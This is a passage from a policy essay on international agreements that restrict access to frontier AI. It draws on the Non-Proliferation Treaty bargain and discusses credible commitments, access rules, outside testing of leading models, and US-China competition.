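Suppose that losing access costs a country 2 percent of national income, the restriction prevents losses of 1 percent, and the promised benefits are worth 1.5 percent. If its government were certain of receiving those benefits, it would gain 2.5 percent in return for the 2 percent it lost, and should accept. If the record of Article VI led it to give the promise only an even chance, it would expect to gain 1.75 percent and should refuse. The leaders would then have to offer more or make the promise more believable. These figures are also invented, but they show how breaking one bargain can make the next harder to secure.

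If the countries leading in AI funded computing centres abroad before the restrictions began, recipients would not have to trust them to keep that part of the deal. The restrictions could also lapse automatically if the leading countries missed a payment or refused an inspection. The non-nuclear states gave up much of their leverage when they agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. An AI agreement that had to be renewed every three years would preserve the recipients' leverage and let governments revise outdated technical thresholds.

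Access would also need rules. After June, a foreign government could reasonably ask for at least notice before a cut-off, published reasons and time to move essential services to another model. An attack in progress might require an emergency exception. Foreign hospitals, banks and power companies should be able to apply for early defensive access on the same terms as American ones, since criminals attack them across borders. The leading countries would also have to submit their own strongest models to outside tests, including models they use only internally, because otherwise the countries with the most dangerous systems would face the fewest checks.

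Excluded countries have some leverage because two countries, the United States and China, lead in AI. O'Keefe notes that Chips for Peace might have to compete with Chinese offers of technology with fewer conditions. A government that finds American terms too harsh can turn to Chinese models, and it can turn back if China tightens its export rules. This competition may get excluded countries better terms, but it also gives the United States and China a reason to relax their safety conditions to win customers from each other.
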